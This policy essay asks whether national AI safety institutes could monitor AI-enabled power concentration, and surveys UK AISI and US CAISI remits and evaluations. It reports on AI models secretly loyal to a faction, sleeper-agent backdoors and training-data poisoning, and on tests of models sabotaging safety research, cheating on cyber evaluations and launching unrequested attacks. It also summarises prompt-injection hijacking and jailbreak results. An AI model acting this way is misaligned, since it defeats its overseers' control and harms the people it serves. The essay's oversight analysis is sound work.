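# Could national AI safety institutes monitor AI-enabled concentration of power?

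## What would a monitor of AI-enabled power concentration have to do?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises officials on their dangers. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two around November 2023, and several other countries followed. Their staff mostly study whether a model could help malicious users do harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or making a chemical weapon. A different worry is that people who legitimately control the strongest AI, such as company executives, heads of state and generals, might use it to gain power that nobody else can check. The institutes seem well placed to watch for this because they have technical staff and some of them see new models before the public does. However, each institute belongs to a government that it would also have to watch.

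Here, AI-enabled power concentration means a small group, in a state or a company, using AI to gain control that others can no longer check or reverse. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set a higher bar for the extreme version. AI has to let one actor or a small group acquire power, they have to use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result has to be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. A monitor that waited for proof of irreversibility would report too late for anyone to act, so it has to look for earlier steps.

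### A government case and a company case

A government that wants to do something its people oppose needs other people to carry it out. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence by small steps, this dependence restrains governments. Soldiers, police and intelligence officers can refuse orders, and because they come from the population, a government that harms that population too badly risks losing their protection.

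Suppose a president replaces much of the army with autonomous drones and many civil servants with AI agents, and developers have trained these systems to put the president's commands above the law. Few people are left who could refuse an illegal order. Surveillance software finds the organisers of a protest before the crowd gathers, and a strike by officials changes little because AI agents do most of the work. This is the central danger in *AI-enabled coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025. Even dictators rely on other people today, and a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would end that reliance. The president could reach this position through a series of purchases, each with a defensible reason.

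In companies, as elsewhere, large undertakings have needed large workforces, and leaders have had to persuade those workers that the work is at least acceptable. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the Manhattan Project had 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon has 1.5 million. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI systems internally, describes an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model and begins to use it for personal ends. The Forethought report describes how such a group could extend its influence beyond the company. It could train the model to be secretly loyal to the group, have that model help build successors with the same loyalty, and sell the successors to governments and armies. Researchers have already built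 proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a model called Mythos with much stronger hacking skills, and set up a project named Glasswing to strengthen the defences of critical organisations before deploying the model. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Glasswing is a useful precedent for handling a dangerous model, but that it also lets a few private actors decide who gets strategically important technology. Holding the model back was probably the responsible choice, and a monitor would have to be able to record that as well as the power it gave those private actors.

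All of this is reasoning from scenarios, and there are good reasons for doubt. 80,000 Hours concedes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups and that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. Competition between developers might keep strong models in many hands, and AI might never improve itself fast enough to give one company a lasting lead. The Forethought paper focuses on systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning.

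Most known criticism of the Forethought report is in comments on LessWrong, an online forum, and two of the objections matter for a monitor. One commenter, without endorsing the view, pointed out that leaders who take the danger seriously may respond by putting their own allies in charge of supervising AI companies. Such a leader would want to choose the monitor's director. Another questioned whether the problem deserves priority, arguing that preventing a human takeover could be a mistake if it would destroy a tenth of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it, and the human takeover would end the race that makes the AI takeover likely. A reply argued that anyone who attempts a coup with AI must trust the AI with power and cannot use people to control it, because most people oppose the plan, so the attempt itself creates an opportunity for an AI takeover. The reply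 seems mostly right to the extent that the two dangers arise together. The participants also agreed that each countermeasure has to be checked separately for its effect on both dangers. Monitoring looks like one of the safer countermeasures, because it gathers and publishes facts.

### From indicator to warning

The Forethought report closes with a short story set in 2030, in which the US government puts all advanced AI development into one project under a Dr Reeves. He replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. The military deploys the models, and eventually combat robots surround the White House. No outside organisation can detect the hidden loyalty once it is in place, because the project is far ahead of everyone else. But any outsider with permission to look could have detected the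 first step, the replacement of dozens of research teams with systems under Reeves's command, by counting staff.

The monitor must first choose indicators, the facts it will track from year to year. For a government, these might include the share of police or military functions that run without a person who could refuse, and the rules that determine whose orders an AI system obeys. For a company, they might include the gap between its best internal model and its best public one, and the number of people who can use the internal model. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for a composite measure of who holds power over AI, breaks one actor's power over another into parts: the resources it has, the means by which it uses them, which of the other's actions it can influence, and how much it changes their likelihood. It also considers what the weaker side would lose by refusing. This approach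 is helpful but fits the government case imperfectly, because when a drone replaces a soldier, there is no longer anyone whose loss from refusing could be measured.

Its method for choosing indicators is a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts from companies, universities and civil society answer anonymously over several rounds, with feedback between rounds, so that no one person dominates the group. A monitor has to choose its indicators before checking which ones it can measure. Otherwise it will track whatever data happen to be available.

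Next, the monitor has to obtain the data. Companies have little reason to publish the size of their internal lead, and governments classify much of what they do with military AI. A monitor that depends on public documents would miss most of this information.

The monitor then has to judge what it has counted, which is harder than counting. An army may buy drones to save its soldiers' lives, and a company may withhold a model because criminals would misuse it. The monitor can avoid guessing at motives by asking whether someone outside the group, such as a court, parliament, regulator or rival, could still find out about the arrangement and undo it. If the answer has changed from yes to no since the last report, the monitor has a change to report.

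The monitor would have to publish its results and evidence on a fixed schedule, so that everyone notices if a report is missing. The reasoning behind the Power Disparity Index is that holding anyone to account requires someone to first produce an account, and that making power legible lets people contest it.

The last task is to warn particular people who can act in time, which publishing alone does not do. The monitor depends on them because it has no enforcement power of its own. When a company is the problem, the government can act through regulators, contracts and the courts. When the government is the problem, a warning to ministers goes to the people it is about, so it has to reach the legislature, which can summon officials, withhold money and change the law, and judges, who can rule a deployment unlawful if somebody brings a case. The warning can then go to journalists, voters and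 the developers, who can refuse to supply a system. The fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile is worse than either case alone. Officials and company executives sit together on a classified council that runs AI development, and the companies' own systems filter what the public and the other council members learn, so the government would be no help against the companies.

### The institutes

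Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that AI companies cannot "mark their own homework" and called an international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the UK institute grew out of an existing government taskforce and officially started at the summit, and the US institute was founded at the same time within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI policy database, lists Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore as countries that set up equivalents. Together the institutes formed a network, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

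Both founding institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI below) on 14 February 2025 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

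AI safety institutes mainly evaluate models, using structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers write a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, run the model through them, score the results, and compare the scores with those of other models or people. Some evaluations instead test the safeguards by trying to talk a model into helping with something it should refuse. A monitor of power needs to know who uses the model, under whose orders, and what happens to the people it replaces, and model evaluations provide little information about these things.

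Most institutes advise rather than regulate. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists three jobs for them (evaluating AI systems, doing safety research, and passing information between governments, industry and academia) and describes them as separate from direct regulatory power. This is only a partial handicap for a monitor, which also works by informing others. But an institute usually has no power to demand documents from a company, let alone from a ministry.

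### Five tests for a host

A monitor needs to sit within an existing institution, its host. Five tests help distinguish a credible host from one that only has the right staff.

- Mandate. Officials need a written remit that covers their own government's use of AI, because without one they have no answer when a minister tells them to stop; a host fails if its remit reaches only companies, criminals and foreign states.
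- Access to information. A monitor can judge only what it sees, so a host fails if it examines the models that companies choose to lend it and learns nothing about how ministries use them.
- Independence. The people under scrutiny will want to influence the result, and a host fails if those people can dismiss its head, cut its budget or close it.
- Freedom to publish. Parliaments, courts and the public cannot act on a report that stays in a drawer, and a host fails if a minister or a company can block or rewrite an adverse finding, which is a published conclusion that the host's own government is using AI in a way that weakens checks on its power.
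- Competence. The staff must understand AI models and also how institutions lose control of their leaders; a host fails if its experts can measure a model's hacking skill and cannot tell whether a parliament still controls the police.

Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. For example, a body with excellent access but no freedom to publish can only advise the government privately.

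### Has anyone proposed an institute for the job?

No known published proposal names a national AI safety institute as the host of such a monitor. That may be due more to the small size of the field than to the merits of the idea, since 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled power concentration at all.

Some existing proposals come close to describing such a monitor. A policy brief by ControlAI, a campaign group, would have the American institute monitor AI development through a licensing system and keep the President fully informed of AI capabilities and what they mean for national security. The institute would, however, be monitoring companies, and its warnings would go to the head of the executive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI lacks the resources and powers to evaluate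 the most advanced threats independently. The dangers it cites include loss of human control, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and strategic surprise. These are all dangers to a government, but a monitor of power concentration would also have to consider the government as a source of danger.

Still, there is a decent case for the idea, and it rests mostly on the British institute. By its own figures from June 2026, the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Few watchdogs could hire such people from scratch. Their skills are also directly relevant to one part of the problem, the secret loyalties. The defences favoured in the Forethought paper include alignment audits, which check that nobody has trained a model to serve a hidden master. UK AISI already researches how reliably AI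 systems behave as intended, and how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy.

The UK institute also sees leading models before release and has privileged access to how companies develop them. This makes it very well placed to judge how far a company's internal systems have pulled ahead of its public ones. A university or a charity would find part of this difficult to copy. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these need very sensitive knowledge. It also promises "publicly accountable evaluations", a useful phrase for anyone who wants to extend the institute's work.

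The American centre offers much less to build on. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties concerning commercial systems, voluntary agreements with developers, and the AI of foreign adversaries, but none concerning the US government's own use of AI.

A monitor would need someone to report to. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and the institute lists backing from No. 10 as one of its assets. If its staff found that a company was quietly gathering dangerous power, they could tell the Prime Minister almost at once, but they would report findings about the government's own conduct to the same office.

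## What did the UK institute's move from safety to security change?

The minister who renamed UK AISI on 14 February 2025 also narrowed its remit, which matters for the test of mandate. Ministers ruled out work on bias in writing, but much of the institute's other work on harms to society continued and some of it grew, so critics who complained that the government was dropping this work were only partly right. The renaming did not affect scrutiny of the government itself, which was never part of the institute's job.

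### The remit of 2023

The UK government presented the institute's founding paper to Parliament in November 2023. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary who launched the institute, warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". The paper's programme did not directly address this risk. Officials expected the early evaluations to cover capabilities that help malicious users, the strength of safeguards, loss of human control, and societal impacts.

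The old remit's broad "societal impacts" heading covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and "impacts on democracy and trust in institutions". Anyone using that remit to monitor concentration of power would have started from the last phrase. In its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government made a similarly broad promise to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

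The institute did study bias. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment in which staff invented profiles of teenagers, varied their sex and their parents' occupations, and had a language model give them career advice. When a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. Staff also reran an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models produced better images with the same stereotypes.

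The programme was already moving away from bias by then. The staff wrote that they would concentrate next on psychological effects and on how AI changes what people believe. Eight months later, in October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the societal work as testing whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and whether AI advice is safe and beneficial. Bias was not among its examples, though the institute would not be renamed for another four months.

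### What Kyle announced

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign-policy leaders. He made three additions:

- a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images;
- joint work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on what models can do in sensitive areas of science;
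- an instruction to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

Loss of control remained a concern after the move. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic and something to avoid at all costs.

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release of the same day, narrowed the institute's scope by stating that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech had not been one of the 2023 priorities.

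Kyle and his department then gave accounts of the change that do not fit together well. In the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described the priorities the team had always had. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, that the institute would not focus on bias because his department was handling it elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that organisations adopt AI safely.

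The table sets the founding paper of 2023 beside the institute's published programme since the renaming.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Priority | Priority |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | Own team, with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Priority | Priority |
| Safeguards | Priority | Priority |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Under societal impacts | Own research area |
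| Bias and discrimination | Under societal impacts | Ruled out |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | Under societal impacts | No area of its own; some studies of voters |
| AI in critical sectors | Plan to collect data on use | Own team, new in 2025 |
| The government's own use of AI | Absent | Absent, apart from an interest in some public services |

### Did the work change?

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is one check on Kyle's claim. It lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also be used to make weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Other teams work on safeguards and the science of evaluation. The staff described societal resilience as new for 2025, so three months after Kyle narrowed the remit, the institute was starting a programme on how AI affects society.

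Its dated list of posts, which AISI keeps on its website, gives a fair picture of what the teams have produced since:

- **Cyber.** Evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and in July a joint assessment with the American centre of Kimi K3, an open-weight model.
- **Model behaviour.** Tests of whether models would sabotage safety research (April 2026), a report of cheating in all of the institute's cyber evaluations (July), and simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for (September).
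- **Biology.** Two studies in October 2026, on filtering the training data of protein models and on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published description.
- **Crime.** An approach to AI-generated child abuse images (December 2025) and a way of measuring how far models help with fraud (early 2026).
- **Influence on people.** Voters' use of chatbots (September 2025), political persuasion (December), flattery by chatbots (April 2026) and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked (June).
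- **AI in the economy.** A pilot study of productivity at work (February 2026) and an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents can use (spring 2026).

Since the renaming, the list has leaned towards security, with a dozen posts from the red team (the staff who attack models and their safeguards to find weaknesses) and four on human influence. No title on the list is about bias, but that was also true before February 2025. The careers experiment appeared as a case study in a longer paper.

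Kyle was therefore roughly right about the work in progress but wrong about the remit. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director at the time, departed from Kyle's account in *Our 2025 year in review*, writing that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". In 2024 staff could have returned to work on bias whenever they thought it important, but doing so now would go against what a minister has put in writing.

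Substantial societal research survived the move. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has a chapter on it that covers political information and persuasion, emotional dependence, and critical infrastructure. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

The infrastructure study is the closest of these to what a monitor would do. Researchers collected more than 1,000 public connectors that let AI agents use financial tools, and sorted them into five levels by how much the agent can do on its own. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. A monitor would want a similar monthly count for public administration, showing how much authority officials hand to software. But the researchers relied on public listings,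 which would mostly omit a ministry's internal agents, and they could not confirm that the connectors did what their publishers claimed.

One security project is also relevant to secret loyalties. In October 2025 the institute published research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that planting hidden behaviour in a model by corrupting its training data may be easier than researchers had believed. Neither minister's list of priorities mentions secret loyalties, but the institute does some of the research that would help to detect them.

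### The critics and the defence

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the UK institute's scope (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for these harms. Kyle's letter to Onwurah partly answered this, but a programme that supports the development of remedies does not replace a body that tests the leading models.

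Birtwistle also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. The Dutch scandal is presumably the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority's own risk model helped single out families for fraud checks. An institute that evaluates AI companies' models would not have caught that, whether it was called a safety institute or a security institute.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, made the objection most relevant to concentration of power. He argued that if the government stops asking what data companies use to train their models, it leaves those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. The loss was real, because the founding paper had suggested that the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias. The later work on corrupted data covers sabotage by attackers but not a company's own choices about what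 its model learns.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was less worried about the work the institute had dropped than about the work it might take on. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the institute might examine the military's use of frontier models. She welcomed that, but warned that superficial checks could lead to unsafe systems being declared safe, and wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. If she was right about the partnership, the renaming would have brought some of the state's own AI into the institute's remit for the first time. Kyle's letter does not support her interpretation. He wrote that the institute works with the laboratory to assess what advanced models can do in dual-use science, and did not mention how the armed forces use them.

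A reasonable defence of the narrower remit is that the institute's experts are scarce. In early 2024 it had about two dozen researchers and could not test every model that companies released. Peter Wallich, a former risk manager at the institute, describes in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* how rigid promotion rules and slow security clearance make it hard for the public sector to hire and use such people. A university can study biased career advice with any public chatbot, but very few places can test whether an unreleased model helps to build a weapon, so it makes sense for the institute to spend its time on that.

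But scarcity doesn't explain the particular choice ministers made, because universities can also study emotional dependence on chatbots, and the institute kept that work. Kyle's speech suggests another reason, which is that the institute's staff are scientists, not politicians, and so should not decide what counts as bias. This argument protects the institute from a kind of quarrel it would probably lose, but it would also keep the institute from monitoring concentration of power, because whether a government has weakened the checks on its own power is at least as political a question as whether a chatbot is biased.

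### Was the government's own use of AI ever in the remit?

The founding documents do not give the institute this task. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was also responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector, but Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that this responsibility stayed in the department when the taskforce became the institute. Even that responsibility only covered promoting AI in government, not checking the results. In its 2024 paper on evaluations, AISI described its subject as systems "developed by companies".

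The founding paper's scope included narrow AI built for a specific task if it had high potential for harm, so an ambitious director might have used the old remit to examine police surveillance systems. None of the institute's listed publications from that period used the scope this way, and critics who describe the renaming as the end of a broad public watchdog therefore overstate what was lost. The renaming ended a small line of research on bias and closed off some unused possibilities.

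In one respect, the new programme has moved closer to monitoring the state's use of AI. In July 2025, AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* set out the Societal Resilience team's plans to monitor how people and organisations use frontier AI, including unapproved uses, and to build indicators that track the risks over time. The team expressed interest in education, healthcare and justice, which in Britain are largely public services. Its agenda also favours sectors where people encounter AI that they cannot control or consent to, a description that fits benefits offices and courts.

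The team's four priorities are still dangers other than concentration of power: overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence, fraud, and instability in financial markets. Research on overreliance covers what happens if a system fails, but anyone monitoring concentration of power would also have to consider what happens if it works perfectly and does whatever one office tells it. The team gives its risk assessments to the UK government, and the institute otherwise acts as a helper to the civil service. Wallich and a colleague, for instance, developed training in frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. Wallich also observes that AI already influences decisions on welfare and taxation, often before anyone has explicitly approved its role.

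Meanwhile, the government was planning to use much more AI. In the Munich speech, Kyle promised a digital revolution to make the state "smaller, smarter, and more efficient", and on the same day his department announced an agreement with Anthropic that included exploring how its Claude models could improve public services. Such reforms may leave fewer officials who could refuse an improper order, and nobody asked the institute to track this effect.

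UK AISI meets the mandate test better for companies than for ministers. It chooses its research areas partly by whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and an executive who used an unreleased model to seize power would do both. Its researchers already want to study how AI companies could lose control of their own systems, so studying who inside a company controls those systems would be a modest extension. The institute fails the test for the government's own conduct, and would have failed it in 2023 as well. Kyle changed the remit with a speech, a press release and a letter, so a successor could just as easily add the government's use of AI, and another could remove it.

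In autumn 2026, the institute came under pressure as calls to regulate AI grew louder, and Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose. The government's response that October included a further £120 million for the institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, ministers justified the money by the need to withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

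## Who has set the US centre's evaluation agenda since 2025?

The President and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, have set the agenda. In June 2025 Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, rewrote the centre's duties. This went further than Kyle's narrowing of the British remit, after which UK AISI's staff still chose most of their own projects. In July the White House told the US centre whose models to examine, and the centre has since published at least five evaluations of Chinese models. Its staff appear to have measured honestly, but China's is the only government whose messages they have looked for in models' answers.

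### Lutnick's six duties

The original institute was based on an executive order by President Joe Biden. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its job was to develop standards for transparent, robust and reliable models, assess risks, publish safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and convene a consortium on responsible AI. Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office.

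Lutnick announced the replacement on 3 June 2025, "under the direction of President Trump". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six duties. The duty closest to the old mission is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, but it replaces transparency with security.

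The centre must also make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick told it to focus these evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" matters for monitoring power because testers can show in an afternoon that a model writes a working attack on a web browser, but they cannot show in a laboratory that a government is escaping its parliament's control. By the time the evidence of that is clear, it is probably too late to act on it. The list is open-ended, but it omits loss of control over AI, which Kyle kept as a British priority.

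The centre must also assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. Its staff track adoption with measures such as downloads. Someone monitoring concentration of power would want a similar count of AI agents inside federal departments, but Lutnick did not ask for one.

Lutnick asked the centre to look for "malign foreign influence" and security weaknesses in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Finding a secret loyalty in an American model would take very similar skills. This duty covers only adversaries' systems, but in his introduction to the list Lutnick refers more broadly to threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". A determined director could cite that phrase to justify testing an American model for hidden loyalties.

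The centre must also develop methods and run evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It must represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. This advocacy fits poorly with monitoring companies, because foreign regulators are among the few outsiders who can force an American developer to disclose something, and the centre has to argue against some of their rules.

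Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, noticed a contradiction in Lutnick's announcement. Lutnick said that national security standards would no longer limit innovators, then said that the centre would keep their systems secure by those standards.

### The Action Plan and the DeepSeek report

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which gave the centre a specific task within this general remit. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, the plan called for evaluations of the capabilities of leading Chinese models and their alignment with state narratives. The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

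The centre delivered its first report on 30 September, on models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the work as a response to the plan. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by the centre with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, adds that staff ran the DeepSeek models on their own machines instead of using the company's online service, so the results don't reflect any filter the company adds.

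The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. GPT-5-mini did about as well as DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost. The security gaps were much larger. In hijacking tests, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey the instructions than agents running on the leading American models. The hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole login details in simulations. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

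These are serious findings about software that many businesses were adopting, as downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Lutnick presented the findings as a national victory, saying the report was clear "that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, called the report a preliminary snapshot and noted that it left out Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Four American models are enough for a comparison, so Grok's absence doesn't show favouritism, but readers cannot tell from the results how secure Grok was.

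### Did politics reach the results?

The table lists the centre's evaluations of Chinese models from that report to July 2026. Most of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

| Published | Model | Compared with | Main result | Test of Chinese government narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Yes |
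| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | Most capable Chinese model at release, modest gain on V3.1 | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the US frontier | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release | No |
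| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with UK AISI | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | Well behind the best US models in cyber tests | No |

The staff published results that did not suit Lutnick's message. On one mathematics test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. Lutnick's department had emphasised DeepSeek's higher costs in 2025, but CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

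The same report explains how the staff arrived at "eight months". They borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The staff estimated these values from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, then eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. The centre had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them used tasks that the models were unlikely to have met in training, which is some evidence against American bias as the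 reason for the gap.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is similarly mixed. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points on a test of building software exploits, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it refused none of ten such tasks. However, publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, and it seemed more robust than other open-weight models.

The report on GLM-5.2 also includes a page on Z.ai's business. The company's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, and its 2025 revenue was $105 million. A monitor concerned about companies' power would want a similar page on each American developer that also gave the size of its internal lead.

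The focus on China has a technical explanation as well as a political one. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, choosing them because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in cyber tasks when it came out. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, they looked only at cyber capability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the best American models reached step 28.5. An institute with no interest in China would still have had good reasons to run that test in 2026.

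### Scoring models against Chinese government claims

The measure of political narratives is harder to explain that way. For the DeepSeek report, the staff asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American models. The rates were fairly low. Ticong gives 5% for DeepSeek V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models.

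CAISI's staff enlarged the question set for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the later scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. That evaluation used a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The staff call this a measure of censorship, which is a little imprecise, because a model that refuses to discuss a subject is heavily censored but presumably scores low, since it repeats no talking points.

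The centre also applied the measure to American models, scoring American reference models in the DeepSeek report and GPT-5 in the Kimi report for comparison with the Chinese models. But the talking points it tested for were always Beijing's, and none of the five evaluations tests whether any model, American or Chinese, repeats misleading claims by the US government. The test no longer appears in the 2026 reports, so the centre evidently had some latitude in how it carried out the plan.

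An American version would be easy to design. It would need a list of disputed official claims, questions about them in several languages, and the same scoring method. The results would be useful to a monitor, because a government that could get developers to build its version of events into widely used chatbots would make it harder for people to find out what it was doing. The list is the obstacle, because someone in Lutnick's department would have to write down which of the President's claims are misleading, and the President had just told that department's standards agency to stop treating misinformation as a risk in its guidance.

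### The new name in 2026

Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump signed an executive order on Tuesday 29 September 2026. The order, titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for artificial intelligence and AI as far as the law permits. Federal agencies "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. NIST had changed the title of its main AI page by the following afternoon, and the centre's new name, CAISSI, appears to come from the same order.

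The centre's duties stayed the same. The six duties on NIST's page for CAISSI match the six Lutnick listed in June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page also refers to "NIST staff" where Lutnick had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, but this looks like an administrative detail.

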